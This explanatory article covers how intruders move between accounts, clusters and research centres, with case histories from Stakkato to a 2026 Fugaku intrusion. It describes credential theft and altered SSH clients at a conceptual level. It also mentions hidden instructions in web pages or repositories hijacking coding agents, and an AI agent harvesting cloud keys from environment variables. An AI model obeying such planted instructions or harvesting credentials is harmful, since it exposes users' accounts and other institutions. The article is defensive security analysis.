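# Lateral movement across shared GPU servers and research clusters

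## Users, machines and storage on a shared cluster

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first account or machine they take over to others. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, describes it as the techniques for entering and controlling remote systems on a network. It notes that an intruder who uses legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be stealthier than one who installs new software. MITRE's description suits an office, where each employee has a computer and the intruder has to move between them. On a research cluster, also called a high-performance computing (HPC) cluster, many researchers share a group of machines with common accounts and storage. An intruder there may not need a second machine, because forty people can be working on the same host at once, with all their files on the same storage. The same is true of a single server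 with a few graphics processors (GPUs) that a laboratory shares.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into four zones. Users enter through the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Their programs run in the computing zone, which can have from a few machines to tens of thousands, and their data is kept in the storage zone. Administrators configure the cluster from the management zone, which ordinary users have no reason to enter.

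### One researcher's day

A researcher who wants to train a model uses SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines over an encrypted connection, to connect from her laptop to a login node, where users edit files and submit jobs. Some sites put another machine in front of the login nodes. At the University of Arizona, users first connect to a gatekeeper host and from there to one of two login nodes, according to the university's *System Layout*.

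A user proves her identity to the cluster with a pair of keys. The public key is stored on the cluster, in a list of accepted keys in her home directory, her personal storage area. The private key is a secret file on her laptop. Her SSH program uses it to sign a login request, and the cluster checks the signature against the public key. Anyone with a copy of the private key can log in under her name, so QMUL (Queen Mary University of London) tells its users never to upload one to a remote server and to protect it with a passphrase, which encrypts the file. To avoid typing the passphrase at every login, many people unlock the key once and leave it with an SSH agent, a program that signs requests for them. Many centres also require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a one-time code.

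A file that a user creates in her home directory on a login node, such as a training script, is also available on every compute node (the machines that run users' jobs). This is because all the nodes mount the same storage, as RCAC, Purdue University's computing centre, explains to new users. Clusters often do this with NFS, the Network File System. The user doesn't have to copy her files between machines, but a private key that she has left in her home directory, against advice, is also accessible from every machine in the cluster.

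A researcher on a shared cluster can't just start a training run, because other people want the GPUs. A scheduler queues the jobs and assigns them to compute nodes. Slurm is a widely used scheduler. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* describes a central controller on a management node and a smaller program on each compute node. It defines jobs as allocations of resources to a user for a set time. Suppose the researcher asks for four GPUs for six hours. When they are free, Slurm starts her script under her own user identity, so the script can open whatever she can open. Another user's job may be running on the same node unless the administrators have chosen otherwise.

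Her script runs inside a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. A container runs on its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and is only partly isolated from the host. This isolation tends to be weaker on clusters. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory separates the users of its supercomputers, and notes that containers built for HPC often give programs inside them direct access to the host's file systems. A malicious library inside such a container could therefore read her home directory much as it could outside.

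A researcher who wants to share results with a colleague at another university sends them through a data transfer node. She needs a credential that the other university accepts, such as a second SSH key or a token (a string of characters that a service takes in place of a password). To run the transfer unattended, she has to store the credential. In *HPC Cybersecurity Best Practices*, training slides for users of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputers, Adamson advises them to keep as few stored credentials as possible, including those in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) and on command lines. He lists future members of the same project and the developers of any code the user runs among the people who might read them.

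In 2026, a coding agent may type many of a cluster user's commands. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes how agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit files, run commands and submit Slurm scripts on the University of Southern California's clusters. Linux gives an agent the same permissions as the user who runs it. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, recommends a mode in which the agent can write only inside a working directory, but it can still read everything the user can. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, warns that instructions hidden in a web page or code repository can hijack an agent that reads them. An outsider could then act from inside the user's account without stealing a credential. Sites disagree about how much to allow; the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy bars agents from submitting jobs on their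 own or running unattended.

### Users, groups and root

What a program may do on Linux depends largely on which user it runs as. Every account has a number and belongs to one or more groups. Every file has one owner and one group, and its permissions specify separately whether the owner, the group's members and everybody else can read, write or execute it.

Execute permission on an ordinary file lets a user run it as a program. On a directory, read lets a user list the names inside, execute lets the user reach the files themselves, and write (together with execute) lets the user add, rename and delete entries. People often miss that someone who can write to a directory can usually delete a file in it and put another in its place, even without permission to change the file. The permissions `rwxr-x---` on a directory mean that the owner can do everything, the group can list and enter it, and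 everybody else can do nothing.

Projects share data through groups. Prout and colleagues explain that at Lincoln Laboratory, an approved project group is the only intended way for users to share, and that each group has a "data steward", usually the project's leader, who approves its members.

Root is the administrator account, which can bypass file permissions on its own machine. Many systems let chosen users run commands as root through a tool called sudo. Guo and colleagues point out that cluster nodes that mount a shared file system usually enforce its access rules themselves, so an intruder who controls a node may be able to pose as any user whose files are on that storage. They warn that, depending on configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. They also warn that file permissions and the operating system's own checks are often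 all that separates one user from another.

### Who runs the machines

How well those boundaries hold depends a good deal on who maintains them. At the small end, a laboratory's own students run its GPU server. Columbia University's *How to Grant Lab GPU SSH Access to a New Project Student* instructs the doctoral student who manages such a server to become root, create the account and add the newcomer to the group allowed to log in. For group projects, the page suggests a shared account, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell who ran a command.

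The University at Buffalo's computer science department once let research groups manage their own servers, including updates, backups and security fixes. IT staff required an administrator account on each machine, partly because sometimes everyone who had set up a server had left or lost the credentials, according to the university's *Research Server Management*. The university has since ended the arrangement. IT staff now set up all new servers and are to take over the old ones.

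A shared GPU server typically stores code, datasets, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and its users' personal tokens for cloud services and code-hosting sites. Some of this is shared by design. The Text Machine laboratory's wiki page *How to create an account, who has sudo, soft- and hardware setups* describes a common directory of downloaded models and datasets on each server, which saves hundreds of gigabytes.

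A managed campus or national cluster has professional administrators, and its users do not have root. Nath, Soneji and colleagues (2025), in *It's almost like Frankenstein*, interviewed 10 administrators and 14 researchers at 12 institutions about access in practice. A professor sponsors each student's account, and the staff usually group users by professor or project. Access within a group is mostly informal, and 12 of the 14 researchers said their teams decided it by trust and mutual understanding. One shared an account with four teammates, and another could get into the professor's folder and other people's. Removing people who had left was a weak point almost everywhere it came up, and one researcher explained that the professor sometimes forgets. The figure of 12 out of 14 means little in such a small group of volunteers, but administrators and researchers independently complained of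 the same thing. These clusters hold the code and data of many unrelated projects, sometimes including health records or other legally restricted data, and the same assortment of keys and tokens in home directories.

Companies publish much less about their AI research clusters. An in-house infrastructure team would normally administer one, and the users are mostly employees, so fewer outsiders have accounts. The stored data is worth more to a thief because it includes unreleased model weights, training code, proprietary data, and tokens for the company's cloud accounts. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), a later NIST publication, adapts 60 standard security controls to clusters and cites the protection of AI models as a reason for securing them.

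The cloud tokens are especially important because they give access to systems outside the cluster. *Every credential was a read*, by the security vendor Delinea, analyzes an AI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The agent found Amazon cloud keys and a fixed database password by reading the environment variables of a data-processing worker, without running any code on the machine. The worker was not part of a research cluster, and Delinea has an interest in selling credential protection, but cluster users often pass secrets to their jobs through environment variables too.

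### Why a cluster is not an office network

An organisation's IT department can't protect a cluster the way it protects other systems. The main reason, according to Prout and colleagues, is that nearly every cluster user writes code, though most are not experts in software development. Much of that code is what they call "version 0", an early prototype with bugs and no security yet. Because unfamiliar programs are the normal workload on a cluster, the IT department can't approve a short list of applications and treat anything else as suspicious, as it can in an office. The established libraries add little protection. Implementations of MPI, the standard by which the parts of a job on different nodes exchange data, neither encrypt the data nor verify who is at the other end.

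Cluster users also come from several organisations, each with its own rules and goals, so no single employer can set policy for all of them or require the same training. At a university, new students arrive every autumn.

Security measures can also slow a cluster down. Prout and colleagues report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, reduced performance by 15 to 40 per cent, and that some industries refused to accept the loss and ran unpatched. Clusters have at times gone without overlapping defences for the same reason, since each layer adds delay. Guo and colleagues note that data transfer nodes often do without an ordinary firewall because it would slow them down, and that malware scanners designed for one laptop cannot cope with a petabyte of files.

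Performance is a weaker reason for leaving out security controls than administrators sometimes suggest. Prout and colleagues argue that many controls do not slow a system at all, and Lincoln Laboratory relies heavily on these, for instance by hiding users' processes from one another. The laboratory gave up on making everyone's code secure and instead tries to confine the damage from insecure code to one user's account. Prout and colleagues built the system they describe, and their paper does not measure how many intrusions the approach has prevented. Still, the alternative would be to teach secure programming to every new user, every year, and then to fix commercial software that users cannot change.

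### Three kinds of step

An attacker usually gains access to a first account when its owner logs in from a computer the attacker has already compromised. According to NERSC's *Cybersecurity Tutorial*, a keylogger on that computer typically captures the password. The intruder can then take three kinds of step.

One way to move laterally through a shared cluster is from one user's account to another's. This takes no special privileges, only something the other user has left exposed, such as a readable private key, a token in a job script, or a program in a shared directory that the intruder can alter and the other user will later run. An intruder who takes over a shared account doesn't need even that, because they already have access to everything its users keep there.

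To get from a user account to root, an intruder needs a software flaw or a configuration mistake, such as a sudo rule that allows too much. Root access is far more useful to the intruder. According to NERSC, an intruder with root can replace the SSH login program with a modified version that steals the credentials of users who log in afterwards. The intruder then no longer depends on users being careless with their credentials.

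Intruders can move from one site to another because researchers collaborate across institutions. After a run of intrusions in 2020, Duo, a company that sells login security, observed that many users of academic supercomputers have accounts at several institutions. SSH keeps a file of the machines a user has connected to before, and NERSC warns that an intruder can read it and try the stolen credential on each one. Movement between sites is also the hardest step for an administrator to prevent, because part of it happens on another institution's system.

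The steps can come in any order. In a scenario Adamson presents to Oak Ridge's users, the attacker steals a credential at an outside institution, logs in with it, waits for a chance to gain higher privileges, and only then starts collecting other people's credentials. During the wait, administrators would see little more than a familiar user logging in.

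## Intrusions that spread by stolen SSH logins, 2004 to 2021

### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

Intruders have moved between research clusters on stolen SSH logins for more than twenty years. The first large series of intrusions on record is called Stakkato, after the alleged intruder's alias. Wikipedia's *Stakkato* dates it from at least December 2003 to May 2005 and lists Stanford, Caltech, the University of Illinois and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) among the targets. SDSC belonged to TeraGrid, which linked research supercomputers across the United States. Singer's February 2005 article *Tempting Fate* describes the intrusion at SDSC from the security staff's point of view and lists their mistakes. It does not name the intruder, who was still attacking other sites when Singer wrote it.

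SDSC first heard of break-ins elsewhere in December 2003 (the article gives 2004, evidently a mistake). The intruder had gained root access to machines at other sites and replaced the SSH client, the program a user runs to log in to another machine, with a copy that recorded usernames and passwords. When researchers logged in to SDSC from those machines, the altered client recorded their SDSC passwords. In March 2004, SDSC's logs showed a login to one such user's account from a collaborating site, followed within a minute by another from a cable modem in the Pacific Northwest. Whoever made the second login then tried the same username and password on one SDSC system after another, and got into every system where the user had an account.

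On one workstation the intruder became root, probably through a flaw in the kernel. SDSC had installed the patch but had not restarted the machine, so the flawed kernel was still running. Root can switch to any other user without a password, so the intruder posed as an administrator and entered the host from which SDSC configured its other machines. Sudo on that host required a separate credential that the intruder did not have, and the failed attempt to use it sent the staff an automatic email. If sudo had not required that credential, the intruder might have gone from one researcher's password to root on most of the site.

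The clean-up took several rounds. The staff patched and restarted the type of machine they knew to be at risk, but the intruder came back through another type. In all, the intruder gained root access to eight of several hundred machines, and emailed insults to every address they could find at the centre and the neighbouring university. After a spokesman told the press that the attacker had not reached SDSC's infrastructure, the intruder gained root access to a supercomputer's login node, quoted the story to everyone logged in and shut the machine down. The intruder was also quietly collecting passwords. Another university found a password-guessing program on its cluster, working through part of SDSC's password file.

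Then another university found a copy of Singer's own inbox, with messages from a couple of weeks after the clean-up. No machine showed signs of a new root intrusion, and his account had no suspicious logins. After several more weeks, the staff found the cause. SDSC's file server accepted NFS requests from programs that ordinary users ran and did not check the user number in each request, so anyone with an ordinary account could read and write other users' files. The server used root squashing, a setting that stops a remote root user from being treated as root, but this did not protect ordinary users' files. The intruder had added keys to other people's lists of accepted keys, which may explain how the intruder kept getting into accounts after several thousand users had changed their passwords.

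Before SDSC could fix the server, the intruder erased a couple of home directories, and the centre disconnected itself from the internet. Singer does not say how long the outage lasted. The fix was a change to a single kernel parameter. The intruder needed no root access to get from one user's files to another's, which is a serious concern for anyone who runs a shared cluster.

*Our Current Threat Environment*, by Nixon (2013) of Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, describes the same intruder's routine across many sites. After logging in with a stolen account, the intruder worked out who the administrators were and which machines shared the storage, then tried the login on all of those machines. The easiest way to get root was through a machine with an unpatched kernel, often an old, forgotten one. If the file server lacked root squashing, the intruder could hide a program in shared storage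 that gave them root wherever they ran it. Singer knew of one site where this had happened. At other sites, the intruder altered the shared software or put a password-recording SSH client in a user's home directory, preferably an administrator's, and used the collected passwords to get into the next site.

Nixon puts the total at more than 1,000 sites in 18 months, with damage worth millions. A court convicted a 16-year-old of only six intrusions, suspended the sentence because of the defendant's age and awarded some tens of thousands of euros in damages. A May 2005 newspaper report, which Nixon reproduces, left open whether the intruder was one person or a small group. The link between the teenager and most of the sites therefore rests on investigators' judgement rather than a verdict.

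The method still worked in 2011, when an intruder became root on at least three machines of the University of Oslo's Titan cluster and installed SSH programs that recorded passwords. Nixon helped trace the likely entry to the account of a user from a European astrophysics centre, where many machines were compromised. The trail then led to three or four large astrophysics sites around the world. His best guess is that the intruder became root through a publicly known flaw that Titan had not patched. He attributed 90 per cent of incidents among research centres to stolen or weak SSH credentials, though his slides include no count to support the figure.

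### The European wave of May 2020

ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, went offline on 11 May 2020. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) report in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that its manufacturer, Cray/HPE, had recognised traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about. Within days, many other centres had closed their systems to outside users. SecurityWeek listed three systems at Jülich among the German victims, and Duo also named Dresden. *IT security incident*, a notice from Baden-Württemberg's bwHPC, listed five more, including Stuttgart's Hawk.

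The intruders seem to have been inside for months by then. The operators of Freiburg's NEMO cluster said the attacks might have begun on 9 January and that the intruders had used a stolen user account and obtained root, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*. In an interview published by LRZ as *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, also dated the first attacks to the beginning of the year. He said the intruders had apparently hijacked users' accounts, jumped from local computers to the supercomputer, and then moved from centre to centre.

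One affected cluster, Balena at the University of Bath, had 400 users, half of them students. Davenport (2026), who led the response, gives an hourly timeline in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. On the afternoon of 12 May, his team identified an account with onward access to Balena. At 18:00, the system administrator saw no sign that the intruders had gained root access. By 14:40 the next day, the administrator believed that they had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline. Davenport later told a senior colleague that the intruders had probably entered the UK through ARCHER and reached Bath by "leapfrogging" from other centres where its users had accounts.

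SSH keeps a file of the machines a user has visited, and many users keep a second file that lists the username and key for each remote system. An intruder who finds both files and a private key with no passphrase has everything needed for the next login. Davenport points out that administrators cannot tell whether a private key has a passphrase, or even which machines it is on, because a cluster holds only the public key. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) quotes an anonymous post by someone who said they worked on a British cluster and had just revoked every user's SSH credentials because some people's private keys had no passphrase.

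Nobody has published how the intruders became root. Investigators found two programs the intruders left behind. One gave a root command line to whoever ran it, so the intruders could use it to regain root after first getting it some other way. The other removed their traces from log files. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, a report by the technology site ZDNet, included Cado Security's suspicion that the intruders had exploited CVE-2019-15666, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The evidence for this is thin, because in Cado's own analysis the flaw appears only in the anonymous post, preceded by the word "possibly".

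Which flaw the intruders used matters to administrators, because a prompt update would have closed one from 2019. Davenport thinks they used a flaw that had no patch yet, and says that the unclassified world still does not know what it was. Bath reopened Balena with the latest updates but no assurance that they had fixed the flaw.

#### Mining, and centres that gave no motive

The evidence does not establish that the whole wave was a scheme to mine cryptocurrency, although many accounts describe it that way. The claim goes back to an advisory from the security team of EGI, a body that coordinates shared research computing across Europe. The advisory covered two incidents that, as SecurityWeek reported, "may or may not be correlated". It described intruders who moved between victims on stolen SSH credentials, using some machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency, and others to relay traffic.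 In one case the mining ran only at night, most likely to avoid detection, according to The Cyber Post.

The two incidents look different in hindsight. *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021), which drew on months of investigation by several response teams, describes the incident that EGI numbered in April as a mining campaign with its own tools. The May incident was the most widespread, and nobody identified a payload, a program that would show what the intruders wanted. During the response, British centres circulated a digital fingerprint of the log-cleaning program. It matches one that Cado published for the May incident, so the British evidence belongs with that incident.

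Cado saw links between the two campaigns. Both involved logins from a compromised machine at a university in Kraków. Both also involved a China Science and Technology Network server that had at some point used the same security certificate as the mining operation's server. Cado thought that, if the mining reports were true, the attackers were more likely to be financially motivated criminals than spies. But more than one intruder could have used the hijacked machines, and Léveillé and Sanmillan still could not say whether the campaigns were connected.

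The University of Edinburgh said that reports of mining at ARCHER were incorrect and that it had found no evidence of harm to research, client or personal data, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage. Kranzlmüller said that mining and the theft of coronavirus research were both only theories. EGI (2020) wrote on 20 May that mining malware had affected the victims only "in some instances". But nine days later, in *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) reported mining across the whole group of nearly a dozen centres.

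#### Downtime

The shutdowns lasted from about a week and a half to four months. CSCS (2020), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, restored access within two weeks, while the investigation was still open. At Karlsruhe, the operators banned SSH keys when the systems came back, which cut off researchers whose software logged in automatically. They allowed keys again some weeks later, mostly with a second factor (bwHPC, 2020). The longest of these closures was in the Ruhr. University of Duisburg-Essen's *IT security* describes extensive inspection there before even a restricted service resumed.

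| System | Offline | Back in service | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May | Simpson and colleagues |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | Davenport |
| CSCS systems, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May | CSCS |
| SuperMUC-NG, Leibniz centre | Mid-May | Planned for early June, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. only | LRZ |
| bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June | bwHPC |
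| magnitUDE, Duisburg-Essen | May | September, with restrictions | University of Duisburg-Essen |

SuperMUC-NG kept running jobs while it was closed, but its users could not collect the results. Several German systems with coronavirus projects went offline so abruptly that the researchers could not back up their data first, according to RWTH Aachen's *CLAIX-2018 contributes to the Sars-CoV-2 research* (2020).

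Operators sometimes took systems offline without evidence of a break-in, so the number of closed systems is not a reliable count of victims. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that the operators of Isambard, a regional cluster in the west of England, shut it down without such evidence. The computing centre in Göttingen checked its systems, found no traces of an intrusion and stayed open, according to GWDG's *Information* for users.

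Investigators have not publicly identified the intruders. The logins came partly from Chinese networks, which led to talk of Chinese spies, but Cado says those networks were themselves compromised, so the addresses show only the last networks the intruders connected through. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence for a Chinese origin. It is also unclear whether the intruders took anything. LRZ (2020) wrote in a newsletter of 4 June that police and five of its own staff were still investigating whether anyone had stolen or falsified data, and Davenport had no evidence either way at Bath.

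### Kobalos

Kobalos is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a machine, and it runs on Linux and two other operating systems. Research at the security company ESET brought it to light, and Léveillé and Sanmillan published the company's analysis in January 2021. One victim had confirmed an intrusion from late 2019, and the operators stayed active throughout 2020. Only tens of machines were infected, but the victims included research clusters, university servers, a large internet provider in Asia and a company that sells security software.

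Most of the infected machines the two researchers investigated also had an altered SSH client, much like the one in the Stakkato intrusions. Whenever someone used it to log in to another machine, it saved the username, password and destination in an encrypted file. ESET warned that this affected anyone who used the client. A researcher who used it to log in from an infected cluster to her home university would have given the operators their next target and her password for it. After the SDSC intrusion, Singer had begun to log in only from his laptop, with a private key that had never left it, so he never had to type a password into a cluster's SSH client. ESET also recommended a second factor, so that a recorded password would not be enough to log in.

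Replacing the system's SSH client requires root access, and ESET does not know how the operators obtained it or how they first got in. Léveillé and Sanmillan suspect stolen credentials in some cases. Some victims ran old or unsupported software, so the operators could plausibly have exploited a known flaw in others.

The backdoor was harder to find than the altered client. On some machines the operators had put it inside the SSH server, the program that accepts incoming logins, so it survived restarts. It did nothing until a connection came from a particular port number, and then it required its own key and password. The operators could also use any infected machine as a relay to the others, so an administrator examining network traffic might see only connections from another infected server, not the operators' address.

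The Kobalos backdoor let its operators read and write files and run any command. ESET found no sign of what they used it for. The machines had no malware besides the backdoor and the altered SSH client, and none of the backdoor's functions pointed to a purpose such as mining or spying. ESET gives no figures for downtime.

The timing of the Kobalos attacks suggests a possible connection with the European wave. ESET had worked with the security team at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers* quotes it as saying that Kobalos came before the other incidents. Léveillé and Sanmillan count Kobalos as the first of three campaigns against research computing between late 2019 and mid-2020. The campaigns used some of the same network addresses but differed in tools, tactics and level of skill. After many months of investigation, the response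 teams could not determine whether the campaigns were connected or coincidental.

### Who ends up in the record

Most of these intrusions became public because somebody lost service. SDSC's intruder shut down a supercomputer, and the centres attacked in 2020 had to explain to users why they could not log in. Leal, Wright-Hamor and colleagues, in *Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks* (2023), examined a wider set of six publicly documented attacks on research computers, and in every one the operators had to shut the system down completely. A centre that never loses service has little reason to announce an intrusion, so these cases do not show that intrusions usually end in a shutdown. Leal and colleagues warn that public cases are few and may not give the full picture. They also present an uncertain motive as fact, listing espionage among the attackers' intentions and citing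 ARCHER's support pages, though ARCHER's quarterly report gives no motive.

ESET's work on Kobalos partly avoids this bias because the company scanned the internet for infected machines instead of waiting for victims to report them. But the scan relied on how the backdoor reacted to a connection from one specific port, so it would have missed copies that only made outgoing connections and copies on compute nodes that the internet cannot reach. ESET notified the victims it found, and its paper identifies them only by region and type of organisation.

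Kranzlmüller was confident that his centre would notice a sudden rise in power consumption or a large unannounced transfer of data. Watching for these would catch a mining operation, and perhaps the theft of a large dataset, but not someone copying a colleague's private key, which takes up a few kilobytes at most.

A centre's statement that it found no evidence of theft is only as reliable as its logs. The 2020 intruders had a program for cleaning logs, and Léveillé and Sanmillan write that most of the research-computing victims were poorly prepared for forensic work, especially for tracing who had done what. Early statements are even less reliable. At Bath, the administrator's view changed in less than a day.

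Official statistics add little information. In *IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen*, Adjei (2020), a member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government about attacks on hospitals, universities and research institutes. The government found four attacks on universities in the police records for 2017 to 2019, all of them in 2019, and the police had identified no culprit in any of them. When the government asked national research organisations outside the universities, they reported ten incidents for 2018 and 2019.

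The record of culprits is biased toward intruders who drew attention to themselves. Besides the Stakkato case, Nixon describes a series of intrusions that began at the end of 2011, crossed six countries and ended with the capture of a Dutch 16-year-old. He concluded that the main threat to research computing was a teenager using ten-year-old methods. That was a fair description of the people who had been caught, but one of them had emailed insults to an entire university, and an intruder who wanted unpublished research would have had good reason to avoid notice.

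## Intrusions at research computing centres in 2026

Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, went out of service on 14 November 2026 and still had no return date three weeks later. RIKEN, the government-backed research institute that runs it in Kobe, found that an intruder had been in its internal network between 10 and 13 November and had collected private keys from users' home directories. The Stakkato intruder and those of 2020 had moved between centres using researchers' stolen logins, but this intrusion began with a public web page rather than an ordinary user's account.

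Fugaku is the core of HPCI, a national scheme that connects the computers and storage of Japan's universities and research institutes over a fast network. Many Fugaku users therefore have reason to log in to other centres, and some had left their keys to those centres on Fugaku.

### From a status page to the operations network

The web page was a dashboard that displayed Fugaku's operating status to anyone on the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a news report on RIKEN's first notice of 16 November, the intruder used the dashboard to enter the internal network from which staff operate the machine. The intruder manipulated several servers there and left unauthorised programs on some of them.

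Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) described the target as Fugaku's "operating system", and other foreign coverage repeated this. It looks like a mistranslation of RIKEN's term, 運用系システム, which means the systems used to run the service. These correspond roughly to the management zone in NIST's scheme. An administrator who relied on the English version might look for a flaw in Linux, but it would be more useful to check what their own status page can connect to.

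A status page gets its figures from inside the cluster, usually from the scheduler or a monitoring server. If the web server fetches them itself, it needs a network path into the cluster and often a credential too, and anyone who takes over the web server gets both. It is safer for an internal machine to send a finished copy of the figures to a web server that cannot open connections back into the cluster. The accounts of RIKEN's notices do not describe how its dashboard was connected, but RIKEN has made separating public services from the management network a condition for reopening, which suggests that the two were not separate enough before.

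RIKEN has changed its explanation of the cause. Its first notice listed the software vulnerability that the intruder had exploited as the first thing to fix. On 3 December, RIKEN told a science ministry committee that there had been no such vulnerability. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) reported that the intruder had exploited a combination of individual settings. Installing updates would therefore not have kept the intruder out.

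A vulnerability scanner mostly compares software versions with a list of known flaws, and a configuration audit usually checks settings one at a time, so either could pass a system whose settings are individually defensible but unsafe together. GameBusiness.jp does not identify the settings involved, so administrators at other centres can't check for the same combination. They would have to start at each public service and work out what an intruder could reach from it.

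On 5 November, five days before the intrusion began, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office had given similar advice. It asked organisations to review what they exposed to the internet and keep it to a minimum, after intrusions through administration pages and functions made public by mistake. It also thought it very likely that attackers were using AI to find and break into targets, though nothing published so far shows that the Fugaku intruder used it.

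### Administrator keys and the shutdown

RIKEN and the contractor that maintains Fugaku's operations systems noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November and confirmed the intrusion the next afternoon. On 14 November the science ministry learned that someone had taken keys that gave administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku. The minister, Yoshihiro Seki, disclosed the theft at a press conference three days later, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). The theft may have happened before 14 November, since the date Seki gave was when the ministry learned of it.

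With keys like these, the intruder could have read users' files as root without breaking into each account. This is the most likely explanation of how the intruder got from the operations network to users' files, but it is an inference, because the reports on RIKEN's notices do not connect the two thefts.

The times below come from RIKEN's first notice, as 日本時事新聞 reported it.

| Time (November 2026) | Event |
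|---|---|
| 10th to 13th | Intruder active in the operations network |
| 12th | RIKEN and its contractor detect suspicious traffic |
| 13th, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| 13th, 20:59 | RIKEN reports it to the science ministry |
| 13th, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system through which the intruder entered |
| 14th, 04:30 | RIKEN suspends Fugaku's service and blocks access from outside |
| 14th, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces the administrative keys |
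| 15th, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the other HPCI organisations |
| 15th, 16:18 | RIKEN emails users, stops all jobs and disables every user's login key |

RIKEN took 12 hours from confirming the intrusion to closing Fugaku, and another 16 hours to replace the administrative keys. Jobs kept running for almost a day and a half after the closure. Blocking logins does not stop jobs that are already running, and an intruder with administrator access could have left a program running under any user's name, though there is no report that this happened.

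For other institutions, the most important delay was in notifying users. RIKEN could disable the keys that opened Fugaku, but if a stolen key opened a computer at another university, only the key's owner or that university could disable it. RIKEN emailed the owners almost 48 hours after confirming the intrusion and five days after the intruder first got in. It had told its HPCI partners only a few hours earlier.

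RIKEN also switched off the public dashboard, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026).

### The 430 keys

RIKEN's second notice, on 20 November, gave the first count of stolen credentials. Investigators had found traces of someone collecting and moving 430 private keys from the home directories of some users. The users had kept the keys there to connect to other supercomputers and to cloud services. Of these keys, 233 (54 per cent) had no passphrase.

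Centres rarely publish a count like this. In 2020, the evidence that researchers left their keys unprotected was mostly anecdotal. The 54 per cent still needs some care because it describes keys that people had left on a cluster. People often leave keys there so that a script can log in somewhere unattended, which a passphrase makes difficult. Keys that stay on researchers' laptops may well be better protected. The figure also counts keys, not people. Even if every key had a different owner, they would belong to about one in ten of Fugaku's 4,222 affected users.

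The true number of stolen credentials may be higher than 430. RIKEN said in its first notice that the exposed files included access keys, which programs use to control cloud services. But the 430 credentials counted, made up of the 233 and the 197, are all private keys. Either the intruder took no cloud access keys, or RIKEN has not published a count of them.

Some coverage overstated how many users' credentials were stolen. One version of the headline on Udinmwen's *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) reported the theft of "credentials for over 4,500 users", but that figure is the number of people whose names and email addresses were exposed.

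The intruder tried some of the stolen credentials on outside systems. RIKEN has not named those systems, and it is unclear whether any attempt succeeded. RIKEN said in its December report it had confirmed no other misuse.

#### What a passphrase protects

Whoever took the keys could use the 233 unprotected ones immediately, but would first have to guess the passphrases for the other 197. A server can slow down or record attempts to guess a login password, or lock the account. With a stolen key file, the thief can guess the passphrase on their own hardware, unseen and for as long as they like. A long random passphrase should withstand this, but a short or reused one may not, so RIKEN asked the owners of all 430 keys to revoke them.

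Changing the passphrase on a stolen private key does not help, because it re-encrypts only the owner's copy. The thief's copy still opens with the old passphrase and contains the same key. The owner has to remove the matching public key from every system that accepts it and then create a new pair.

A passphrase also gives little protection to a key that its owner uses on a machine the intruder controls. An intruder with root can record the passphrase as the user types it, as the altered SSH clients in the Stakkato and Kobalos intrusions did with passwords. The intruder can also use the key while an SSH agent holds it unlocked. RIKEN found that the intruder had added or changed scripts on some servers. The purpose of these scripts is not public, so a Fugaku user who typed a passphrase there between 10 and 14 November would be unwise to rely on it.

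#### Kyoto University's response

On the day RIKEN disclosed the Fugaku intrusion, Kyoto University's information institute decided to turn on multi-factor authentication without waiting for a list of stolen keys, so that a private key taken from Fugaku would not be enough to enter Kyoto's own supercomputer. This comes from 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Nikkei Asia.

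The decision made sense given what Kyoto could know at the time. RIKEN did not publish the number of keys for another four days, and it contacted the keys' owners one by one. Kyoto's administrators could not have identified which of their users were at risk, because a cluster has no record of where its users keep their private keys. A second factor protects every account at once, including those of users who miss an emailed warning.

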